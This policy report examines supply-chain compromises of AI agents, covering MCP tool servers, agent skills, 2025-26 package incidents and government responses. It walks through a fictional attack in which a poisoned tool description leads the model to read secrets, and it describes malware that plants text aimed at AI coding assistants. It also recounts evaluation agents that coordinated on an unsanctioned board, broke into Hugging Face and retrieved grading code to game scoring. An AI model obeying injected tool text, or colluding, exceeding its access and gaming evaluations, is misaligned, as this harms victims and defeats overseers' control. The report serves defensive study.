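# Supply-chain compromises of AI agents: national-security matter or ordinary cybersecurity issue

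## How agent software is compromised, and what classifying an incident decides

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. The attacker tampers with one thing upstream, and the victims then install it themselves. Since 2025 attackers have used this method against AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with tools. Governments can respond in roughly three ways. They can treat such a compromise as a threat to the state and let security agencies lead. They can handle it as ordinary cybersecurity, through technical standards, reporting duties, repair, lawsuits and the police. Or they can grade each case and refer only the most serious to security agencies. Few authors have debated this choice directly, and most of the relevant arguments come from work on related questions.

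### Packages, agents and tool servers

Programmers usually build on packages, which are bundles of code that someone else wrote and maintains, often unpaid. Public package registries such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and RubyGems (for Ruby) host these packages. One command downloads a package along with its dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. The third-party code, build systems, registries and update channels behind a piece of software make up its software supply chain. Installing a package can be risky even if nobody uses it, because common package managers let a package run its own code during installation (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *SOK*).

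Agents lengthen this chain. A chatbot returns text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that also keeps track of its situation over many turns, plans sequences of actions and changes its surroundings by calling tools, which may include a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of a model with a data source. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that replaces those connectors with one common interface.

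Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) defines three roles. The host is the application a person uses, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server (or "tool server") is a program that offers tools and data. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) illustrates these roles with a flight booking. A user asks an assistant for a flight from London to New York. The client requests a list of tools from the airline-booking server, which offers flight search, seat selection, reservation and payment. The model picks the search tool, the server runs it, and the results go back to the model, which may then call the next tool. The server can run on a remote machine, or the host can start it as a program on the user's own computer. A server that runs locally is often an ordinary package from npm or PyPI.

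Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated build machines fetch the same code repeatedly. Agents also draw on skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when a task calls for them. In March 2026, Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public skill store, for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Only 44.3% of the skills contained executable code, and the rest were plain language.

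### One compromise, step by step

Suppose that a programmer named Mira maintains tallydesk, a free tool server that lets an agent read the invoices in a company's mailbox and enter them in its accounts. About 3,000 companies use it. (Mira and tallydesk are fictitious.)

The attack begins with an email that imitates a security notice from the registry. Mira types her password and one-time code into a fake login page, which gives the attacker control of her account. Tallydesk itself has not been compromised yet.

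The attacker publishes version 2.4.1. Nearly all of the code is still Mira's, but a few new lines collect the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that the server can reach. The attacker also adds a sentence to the invoice-reading tool's description, instructing the model to open the company's settings file first, "for verification". The release comes from the right account, so it passes any check on the publisher's identity. A listing in the official MCP registry would not have helped either. Errico and colleagues found that publishers must prove they own a code repository or a web domain to be listed, but that the registry requires no review of the code.

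Then the victims install it. Many companies set their machines to install the newest version automatically, so they fetch 2.4.1 overnight. At others, an agent installs it unprompted because a task requires an invoice tool and none is available. Yang and colleagues observe that agents treat such installations as a step in the job rather than a security decision.

Once it runs, the server acts with the agent's permissions. According to the protocol's specification, tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and the protocol cannot enforce the recommended safety principles, such as asking the user before every tool call. Companies also tend to give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that the agents can finish their jobs. At one of Mira's users, the agent has access to the mailbox, the accounts and a key to the company's cloud storage.

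The credentials leave in a web request that looks much like the tool's normal traffic, and the attacker starts using them elsewhere. One key opens a customer database. One victim does the billing for a water utility, and the passwords it stored work on the utility's network. Another victim publishes its own software, so the attacker uses its stolen publishing token to poison that software and reach new victims. By now the registry has removed 2.4.1, which stops new installations, but every affected company still has to find and revoke its own stolen keys.

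A thief looking for cryptocurrency and a foreign intelligence service could take the same steps in the same order up to the point where they steal the credentials. Responders have to make their first decisions without knowing which of the two they face, which makes it hard to use any scheme that classifies incidents by attacker.

### How this differs from an ordinary bad package

Most of this attack would work just as well against software without an agent, but the sentence in the tool description would not. In an ordinary program, a description is documentation that the computer ignores. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that under MCP the model decides whether and when to call a tool by reading its description, which is free text that the protocol does not validate. Whoever writes the description is in effect giving the model instructions. Servers can also attach labels such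 as "read-only" to their tools, but the protocol's maintainers describe every such label as a hint that may be false (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026).

The usual defences, cryptographic signatures and software bills of materials, cannot establish what a package's text will lead a model to do. A signature shows that nobody altered the package after its publisher signed it, and a bill of materials lists its components. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) sets out this limit at length. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds that changing a description alters an agent's behaviour while the code and version number stay the same.

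Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, ran 2,579 trials on four models in simulated email, document and cryptocurrency workflows. They counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls showed that protected data had reached the attacker or that the agent had taken an unauthorised action. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of all trials and in 22.6% of those with poisoned descriptions, the least successful of the three methods tested. An attacker whose code already runs on the victim's machine barely needs a poisoned description. The method is more useful when the malicious server is remote and the valuable data are held behind another, legitimate server. A legal definition of compromise that requires malicious code would miss such an attack, because a poisoned description can be a single English sentence.

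Agents also load components while they work. Yang and colleagues note that developers of conventional programs declare and check libraries before release, whereas an agent assembles its tools and data during the task and picks them based on what their descriptions seem to offer. Even after a careful check, a dependency may update itself an hour later. Errico and colleagues call the deliberate version a "rugpull", in which a server is harmless until people trust it and then changes. This difference matters more for policy than the first. After an incident, a company must work out whether and when it was affected, perhaps with a reporting deadline already running, and last month's inventory doesn't help if the agent started using the tool on Tuesday and stopped on Wednesday.

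A compromise can reach further through an agent because a single client can connect to many servers and present their tools to the model as one list (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, *Systematization of Knowledge*, 2025). The malicious sentence in tallydesk can therefore steer what the agent does with an uncompromised mail server. Researchers have demonstrated this with WhatsApp messages, a case included in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency. Gaire and colleagues conclude that the compromise of one server can cascade through every agent and service that depends on it, though they infer this from the protocol's design, not from a measured rate of spread. Of the features peculiar to agents, this reach bears most directly on whether a state should take an interest, because it affects how many organisations and sectors one stolen account can touch,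 though it is not evidence of who stole the account.

### A flaw, an attack and a distrusted supplier

People who argue about supply-chain security often confuse vulnerabilities, incidents and judgments that a supplier is untrustworthy. A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited or even noticed it. US law, as published on the federal government's GovInfo service, defines the term broadly, as any feature of a machine, a program or a way of working that could help someone get past a security control. An incident is an event in which somebody has got in or is about to. A judgment that a supplier is untrustworthy concerns an organisation, for instance its owners or the government it answers to, and it can be right even if the supplier's product has no known flaw and no attack has ever come through it.

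Among ClawHub skills whose dependencies Li and colleagues could resolve, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. However, input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of those skills. Flaws in the skills' own code were much rarer but much more dangerous. They confirmed such flaws in 315 skills and successfully exploited 21 of the 22 they tried in a sealed test environment. These figures cover mistakes by honest developers, not attacks, because Li and colleagues deliberately excluded malicious skills.

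Tallydesk is the reverse case, an incident that needed no flaw in the product. The same US statute defines a "supply chain compromise" as an incident within the supply chain that an adversary "can leverage, or does leverage" to do harm. Version 2.4.1 would seem to meet that definition even before the attacker used any stolen keys.

Mira, the supplier, is a victim. If she had handed over her account on a government's orders, customers would have good reason never to install her work again, but what happened gives them no such reason. US procurement law has a separate instrument for distrust of a supplier. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), part of the statute in GovInfo's *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities* (2019), gives federal agencies authority over supply-chain risk in what they buy. A formal finding under such a power, called a supply-chain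 risk designation, can keep a product out of government but cannot patch a flaw or revoke a stolen key.

### What classification changes

How an incident is classified determines, among other things, who is in charge. In the United States, a 2021 executive order, available on GovInfo, left civilian federal networks with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It left "national security systems", roughly the military, intelligence and classified ones, with the National Manager, who is the director of the NSA. Most of Mira's users are private companies, which neither CISA nor the National Manager covers under this arrangement. Their first official contact may be the police or a regulator, or they may have none.

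The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives covered organisations 72 hours to report a covered incident to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The duty falls on critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. It therefore depends on who the victim is, regardless of the attacker's identity. Exactly which organisations the act covers depends on a final rule, which was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The water utility in the example would probably be covered, but it is less clear whether its billing contractor would be.

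Secrecy may matter more to the victims than either. Other users of tallydesk most need to know that version 2.4.1 is malicious, and the ordinary practice is to publish that at once. An intelligence agency may have reason to wait, because publishing also warns the attacker and can reveal how the agency found out. The NSA restricts even some of its routine defensive guidance to holders of a defence department access card.

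The classification also affects which powers are available. In an ordinary case, police can seek warrants, prosecutors can bring charges, regulators can impose fines and victims can sue. Treating the incident as a national-security matter adds foreign intelligence collection, economic sanctions, the exclusion of suppliers and, in extreme cases, covert or military operations.

How an incident is classified also affects who pays for it. Ordinarily each victim pays for its own clean-up and then tries to recover the money from a supplier or an insurer, though it can recover little from Mira, who gives her work away. If a government excludes a supplier, the supplier loses sales and its customers pay for a replacement, unless the legislature votes to compensate them. Attribution, a judgment about who carried out an attack, given with a stated level of confidence, can also affect who pays. Many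 cyber-insurance policies exclude war, and some exclude serious state-backed attacks, so an official announcement that a foreign service took the keys could leave a victim without cover.

### Two framings and a test of proportion

The national-security framing treats an incident as a threat to the state, so security agencies lead and the government may consider using exceptional powers. Ordinary cybersecurity governance handles the same incident through technical standards, reporting duties, repair, civil liability and criminal law. It can still be strict, since a regulator's fine can hurt a company more than anything an intelligence agency is likely to do to it. Security agencies also do ordinary cybersecurity work, such as when the NSA publishes a checklist for MCP users, so their involvement doesn't determine which framing applies.

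Proportionality is one way to judge a response under either framing. German courts developed the idea, and European courts have since applied it widely. A measure is proportionate if it suits its aim, nothing less intrusive would achieve that aim, and it protects more than it harms.

Telling all 3,000 companies to delete version 2.4.1 and revoke their keys is easy to justify. There is no good case for barring Mira from government contracts, because the attack never depended on her loyalty and the ban would not hinder the attacker. It is harder to judge the proposal to keep quiet for a week while an intelligence agency watches where the stolen keys turn up. Waiting suits the aim of identifying the attacker, and there may be no less harmful way to do that. Whether the better chance of success justifies another week of thefts depends on who else runs tallydesk, which perhaps nobody will know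 in the first days.

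## Incidents of 2025 and 2026: who attacked, what was taken, who responded

Nearly every step of the tallydesk attack has happened to somebody since August 2025. Criminals or unidentified attackers were behind most of the documented cases. A few have been traced to groups linked to North Korea, and AI agents caused three others without an outside attacker.

### An email tool with one added line

In September 2025 an npm user called "phanpak" uploaded postmark-mcp, a tool server that lets an AI assistant send email through the commercial mail service Postmark. Postmark kept an official server of the same name on the code-hosting site GitHub but had never put it on npm, so the name was free. The Hacker News (2025) dated the upload to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. That version added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email, including any password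 resets and invoices, to an outside address.

Koi, a company that sells software for spotting such packages, noticed the change and wrote to the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Machines that already had the tool would keep copying emails until their owners removed it. Postmark announced it had nothing to do with the package, and told anyone who had used it to remove it and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, dates from 26 September.

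Koi's estimate that about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were affected is a guess, and probably too high. It assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and that each of those was a separate organisation. The Hacker News reported only 1,643 downloads in total, some of them presumably automated. According to the published dates, the 15 clean versions that preceded the malicious one spanned two days, although Koi described the package as a long-trusted tool.

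Koi came closer to naming an individual than investigators did in any other case here. The account apparently belonged to a software engineer in Paris who worked under his real name. Koi could only guess at his motive, with possibilities ranging from money trouble to an offer from somebody else.

### Nx and the intruder who came after

Nx is a tool for building large JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installations a week. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces the maintainers' minute-by-minute account of what went wrong. On 21 August 2025 they added an automated check to their GitHub project with a flaw that let outsiders run commands with the project's own permissions. Somebody pointed this out on X that evening. The maintainers withdrew the check the next day, but copies survived in old branches. On 24 August an attacker used one of these copies to steal the token used to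 publish Nx to npm.

The first malicious releases appeared at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30, a maintainer noticed at 9:58, and npm removed most of the releases at 10:44, a little over four hours after the first appeared. Two related packages remained available until 6:20 the next morning.

Once installed, the malware gathered credentials and posted them in new public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. *S1ngularity*, the company's postmortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), reports that the malware also tried to get AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to list files likely to hold configuration details.

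AI agents may also have installed the malicious releases, since the maintainers listed them among the less obvious ways Nx could have reached a machine. One of the maintainers' own editor plugins fetched the newest version of Nx whenever somebody opened the editor, which is how people without an Nx project lost their credentials. The malicious releases lacked the signed record of origin that recent genuine ones carried. The maintainers could therefore tell that the releases had not come from their own build system, but npm installs packages even without such a record.

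*The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, published by CNCF TAG Security, part of a cloud software foundation, reports that over 1,400 public repositories held stolen credentials. Two days later, in a second wave, attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private code public. BeyondMachines, which tracks security incidents, counted more than 400 affected users and organisations and more than 5,500 repositories in this wave.

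Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes one victim's case in more detail. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled the case and has not named the client. An employee opened a code editor with the Nx plugin, and the malware took the employee's GitHub token. Two days later, an intruder searched the company's private code for more credentials. A day after that, the intruder got into the company's Amazon cloud through the automated link that deploys its software. The company had given that link far broader permissions than it needed, so the intruder used it to create an administrator role. The intruder then copied files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the company's internal code. The company noticed three days after the first theft and removed the intruder quickly.

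Google labels this intruder UNC6426. "UNC" is short for "uncategorised", a label for activity that analysts have not yet tied to a known group. Google calls the people who poisoned Nx "unknown" and does not equate them with UNC6426. The tokens were in public repositories, so a stranger could have picked one up. The intruder who did the worst known harm may therefore have had no part in the original compromise.

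### A worm in the registry

Nearly three weeks after the Nx attack, self-spreading malware that became known as Shai-Hulud hit npm. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, traces the start to a package called @ctrl/tinycolor. The malware stole credentials from the machines of developers who installed an infected package. If it could log in to npm as one of those developers, it inserted itself into the developer's other packages and published them, without a human having to choose the next target.

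CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) dates the public disclosure by the security company Socket to 15 September. The infected packages included some published by CrowdStrike, a large security company. On 23 September the Singaporean agency put the number of infected packages at over 180, while CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put it at over 500.

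In November a second wave of the worm infected the npm package for the MCP server of Postman, which makes tools for programmers and is unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025) is dated 24 November. The attacker need not have been targeting agents, since a worm that spreads through stolen credentials will eventually reach a tool server.

### One criminal campaign through LiteLLM and Bitwarden

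LiteLLM gives programs access to hundreds of language models through one gateway, and agent frameworks and tool servers can install it as a dependency. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, an attacker published a malicious version on PyPI, and a second soon after.

Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) explains that LiteLLM's build system ran the security scanner Trivy without specifying which version to use, and kept its publishing credentials where any step of the build could read them. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials. The attacker then uploaded compromised versions directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes this as part of a series of attacks that began with Trivy on 19 March, continued with a worm on npm and another scanner, and reached telnyx,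 another PyPI package, on 27 March.

Accounts differ on how long the LiteLLM releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. The times in an alert from NHS Digital (2026), part of the English health service, imply just under three hours. LiteLLM's figure cannot be right if it is counted from the upload, because PyPI received its first complaint 79 minutes after that. PyPI runs the registry, so it is best placed to know. A company that relied on the 40-minute figure could have wrongly concluded that it was unaffected, although LiteLLM did advise anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check.

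The download counts differ even more. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported over 40,000, and PyPI later reported over 119,000. PyPI calculated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time requested the newest version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because it specifies exact versions of its dependencies.

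The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. NHS Digital warned that the malware would run whenever any Python program ran in the same environment, even one that never used LiteLLM.

*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is an account by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI. While FutureSearch was trying to warn people, the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attacker had very probably taken over the owner's accounts. PyPI acted on 13 user reports. LiteLLM hired Mandiant, suspended its releases and resumed them on 30 March with a rebuilt publishing system.

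Four weeks after the LiteLLM incident, npm distributed a malicious version of the command-line program for Bitwarden, a password manager. Bitwarden (2026) acknowledged that this happened from 5:57 pm to 7:30 pm US Eastern time on 22 April. Its investigation found no evidence that the attacker had reached customers' stored passwords or its production systems. Sophos, a security company, traced the entry point to a compromised component in Bitwarden's automated build. Palo Alto Networks' *Bitwarden CLI Impersonation Attack Steals Cloud Credentials* (2026) calls the case typosquatting, which means giving a malicious package a name similar to a popular one. That looks wrong, because this package used Bitwarden's own name and distribution channel. It is unclear how many people installed it. Palo Alto Networks reported thousands of downloads, but a user on Bitwarden's forum put the number at 334.

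On the same day, attackers also tampered with developer tools from Checkmarx, another security company. Bitwarden regards this as the wider incident. Sophos found that the malware in those tools took configuration files for Claude and other AI tools, along with the usual keys.

Datadog ties the LiteLLM compromise to a group called TeamPCP, and Palo Alto Networks ties the Bitwarden compromise to the same group. Google tracks the group as UNC6780 and considers it financially motivated. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the group sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion gangs. These companies' agreement is decent evidence, though they may be relying on the same clues.

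From April the group used a newer program, Dustmaker, which also targets AI coding assistants. It plants files in the hidden project folders that the assistants use, and includes text addressed to AI models to avoid detection. Of the thefts described here, this is the most similar to the poisoned sentence in tallydesk's description. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reported that Dustmaker also lets the group publish compromised packages that pass automated trust checks, so defenders can't count on a missing signature to reveal them, as it did with the Nx releases. The malware is now open source, and Google expects imitators, which will make it harder to identify an attacker from the code alone.

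### Thefts linked to North Korea

On 31 March 2026, a week after the LiteLLM compromise, an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish compromised versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests. The malicious versions were available for roughly three hours. Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group that it links to North Korea. ReversingLabs, a company that sells supply-chain security products, has tied another campaign, PromptMink, to the North Korean group Famous Chollima.

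Google's cloud report describes in more detail how one such group, UNC4899, operated inside a company. Mandiant has linked the group to North Korea since 2023. This attack began on a developer's workstation rather than in a registry, so it is related to the other cases but not quite the same kind. The group moved from the workstation to the company's cloud, where it altered the build system so that access tokens appeared in the logs, and used one of those tokens to reach a customer database. It then reset the passwords and second-factor settings of several high-value accounts and withdrew several million dollars in cryptocurrency.

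A group linked to a government may want the same things as an ordinary thief. TeamPCP also collected cloud credentials, and its earlier malware targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

Google reports espionage against AI work. Coker described a campaign by UNC6508, a Chinese state group, against AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. People who call for a national-security response usually have this sort of attacker in mind, but neither Coker nor The Hacker News described the campaign as using a poisoned package.

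### Agents with no outside attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said five agents also ran commands on its research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

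Hugging Face distributes model files, so an intruder there could in principle poison the files other people download. These agents seem to have had a different goal, though Hugging Face would have needed much the same cleanup after a break-in by a criminal.

The public response went through ordinary channels. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In July, Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reported that the director of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had told vendors who are slow to patch to stay out of government. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, relayed warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own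 adoption of AI could open similar paths into government networks. These warnings bring the case closer to national security, although the breach they describe would be an accident rather than an enemy attack.

In May 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, according to the published attribution, and more than 500 packages were removed as malicious. Anthropic has disclosed an incident on PyPI that also had no outside attacker.

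### What governments did in public

Registries and maintainers did the urgent work, usually after an outsider alerted them. Governments came later and mostly gave advice. CISA published its Shai-Hulud alert eight days after the disclosure. It told organisations to check their software for infected packages, go back to versions released before 16 September, replace all developer credentials and require stronger log-ins. CISA did not name an attacker or mention national security in the alert.

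NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) followed on 29 September with a similar description of the worm. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) came out on 1 October, two weeks after the malicious version of that tool was released. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, treated the Nx compromise as an ordinary software vulnerability, listing it as *CVE-2025-10894* with a severity of 9.6 out of 10.

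WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, warned its members about the Shai-Hulud worm in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). It said the worm did not target them directly but posed a "significant indirect supply chain risk" to the water sector and other critical infrastructure. The notice does not report that the worm got into a utility.

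None of this settles whether security agencies took an interest behind the scenes, since they may have had reason to keep quiet.

### The cases compared

| Case | Timing | Route in | Known reach | Attacker, and who identified it | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Malicious from 17 September 2025; deleted by the end of the month | Copy of a genuine tool under the same name | 1,643 downloads, some of them of clean versions | One npm user, motive unknown (Koi) | Koi, Postmark; notice from ThaiCERT |
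| Nx | 26 August 2025; first alarm after 1 h 58 min, most releases removed after 4 h 12 min | Flaw in an automated check, then a stolen publishing token | Over 1,400 public repositories of stolen credentials | Unknown (Google) | Maintainers, npm, GitHub; INCIBE entry |
| Cloud intrusion after Nx | 2025; detected after three days | GitHub token stolen through Nx | One company, with data taken and production systems destroyed | UNC6426, relation to the Nx attacker unclear (Google) | The victim and Mandiant |
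| Shai-Hulud | Disclosed 15 September 2025; second wave in November | Stolen developer credentials, spreading automatically | Over 500 packages in the first wave | Not named by CISA | Alerts from CISA, Singapore and New Zealand |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026; first report after 1 h 19 min, quarantine after 2 h 32 min | Compromised security scanner | Over 119,000 downloads | TeamPCP (Datadog Security Labs), which Google considers financially motivated | PyPI, maintainers, Mandiant; NHS alert |
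| axios | 31 March 2026; roughly 3 h | Maintainer's account | No victim count | UNC1069, linked to North Korea (Google) | Google's public attribution |
| Bitwarden | 22 April 2026; 1 h 33 min | Compromised component in the automated build | 334 downloads or "thousands" | TeamPCP (Palo Alto Networks) | Bitwarden |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | Break-in during a cybersecurity evaluation | About 700 agents took part | OpenAI agents, no outside attacker (METR) | METR's investigation; California's lawsuit |

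Counting the rows is not a reliable way to tell whether criminals carry out most compromises of agents' supply chains, partly because the rows are not independent. The LiteLLM and Bitwarden compromises appear to be the work of one group, and the cloud intrusion began with the Nx compromise.

They are also unusual. PyPI observed that most of the malware it sees arrives as new packages, often with names chosen to be mistaken for popular ones, and that users create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. LiteLLM drew attention because somebody had poisoned a package that people already used. The table includes no skills, although many malicious ones exist. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reported that the security company ESET had examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. During the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious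 rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it thought suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. ESET's figures don't show how many people installed these skills or whether the publishers were thieves or spies.

Most accounts of these incidents come from the victims, who have reputations to protect, or from companies that sell defences. Mario Vuksan, who surveyed several such cases for CyberScoop in October 2026 in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, also sells security products. These interests affect which incidents get a long write-up, though they don't make the facts wrong.

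The public record leaves out any attacks that nobody has noticed. The Nx malware added a command to its victims' settings that tried to shut the machine down whenever they opened a terminal, and BeyondMachines says the resulting crashes helped developers discover the theft. An intelligence service that wanted to keep its access for a year would have left that command out to avoid detection.

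## The case for ordinary cybersecurity governance

Volunteers, registries and private companies did nearly all of the visible work to stop the compromises of 2025 and 2026. There are four arguments for leaving this work to them: the weaknesses are familiar and have known remedies; maintainers, registries and users can act within hours, which states cannot do; defenders need technical details to be public; and exceptional powers burden lawful suppliers and volunteers more than attackers. Hardly anyone has made all four arguments together, and most of the support for them comes from people answering narrower questions, such as how a company should run its agents or whether a certain design counts as a flaw.

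### Old weaknesses, known remedies

Mittwald, a German web host, ran a tool server that let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server to steal users' session tokens, which give access to an account without the password, and broke into 56 customer projects. In *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, written for security engineers, David (2026) concluded that every connector a company exposes is another way in, a lesson that predates AI. The remedies are the usual ones for any programming interface: tokens with narrow permissions, logs, and a review before launch. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools, based on timing in its logs, but the remedies would be the same for an attack carried out by hand.

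The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance on MCP mostly fits this reading. It traces one serious kind of flaw, in which outsiders' input runs as a command, to four entries in a public catalogue of common programming mistakes, and compares another to an item on a 2017 list of web security risks. One of its examples is MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers, which let attackers run commands on a developer's machine. The cause, according to TechInformed, was a missing login check between two parts of the program. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

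### What the security agencies recommend

A competent engineering team could carry out the NSA's advice without help from the state. It would choose tool servers that somebody still maintains, audit their code and run them locally where it could. It would run each tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, and check every input against what the tool expects. It would treat one tool's output as untrusted when passing it to the next, sign sensitive messages and give them an expiry time. It would also log every call, keep an inventory of its servers, follow public notices of new flaws and scan the company's network for unapproved servers.

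Some of these measures would have worked against the attacks of the past year. The NSA recommends filtering outgoing traffic to permit only listed addresses. That should have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending credentials to its lookalike web address. It would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose blind copies went through the same email service as the genuine messages.

The NSA and five other agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States had already published broader guidance on 30 April. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), comes closer than the NSA's sheet to classifying AI security as an ordinary cybersecurity issue. The agencies advise organisations to handle it within established cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems and face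 many of the same threats.

The agencies also advise organisations to keep a register of trusted third-party components, restrict agents to approved versions of approved tools, and consult US guidance on software bills of materials when buying components. They recommend that tool descriptions follow a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They want people to approve high-impact actions, and want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Few companies that connect an agent to their accounts are following the advice about low-risk tasks. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate again recommended minimal permissions, human approval,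 monitoring and the validation of third-party tools.

The same agencies supply the best evidence against the claim that the remedies are known. The NSA states in its sheet that established defences do not adequately address some risks of agents. These risks arise when agents call new tools while they work, when they accept one another's output without checking it, and when information leaks from one task into another. The NSA doesn't think companies can patch these one at a time, and asks for changes from protocol design through to daily monitoring. The allied agencies add that existing tests of agents' security are too unreliable to validate a system properly. So the first argument holds up well for how attackers get in, but less well for what a model does after reading a poisoned description.

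Still, the NSA proposes to close this gap through joint work by software makers, researchers and standards organisations. Some of that work is under way. Anthropic has given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The July 2026 version of MCP tightened the rules for logins and permissions, though the foundation describes the new permission rules as refinements, with no fundamentally new concepts. The foundation also promised to wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Businesses will welcome the notice, but it could leave a dangerous feature in place for a year or more.

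The guidance is weaker evidence about who should lead the response to an attack. Both documents tell organisations how to prepare, and the NSA wrote its sheet as part of its mission to protect military and other national-security systems. The agencies evidently think engineering is necessary, but they don't claim it would be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

### The dispute over OX Security's report

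A host program starts a tool server on a user's machine by passing a command from its settings to the operating system. Anthropic's MCP development kits do this without checking that the command starts a tool server. If the settings contain a command that deletes files, the machine runs it before reporting an error.

This does little harm when only the user can edit the settings. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (April 2026) covers products whose settings other people can edit. OX, which sells software-security tools, ran commands on six live platforms. On LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, any visitor could obtain a session token and then add a command. In the code editor Windsurf, a malicious website could get the editor's agent to write the new settings entry, which ran without further approval. The 200,000 figure in the title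 is an estimate of vulnerable installations, and OX found only a little over 7,000 publicly reachable servers.

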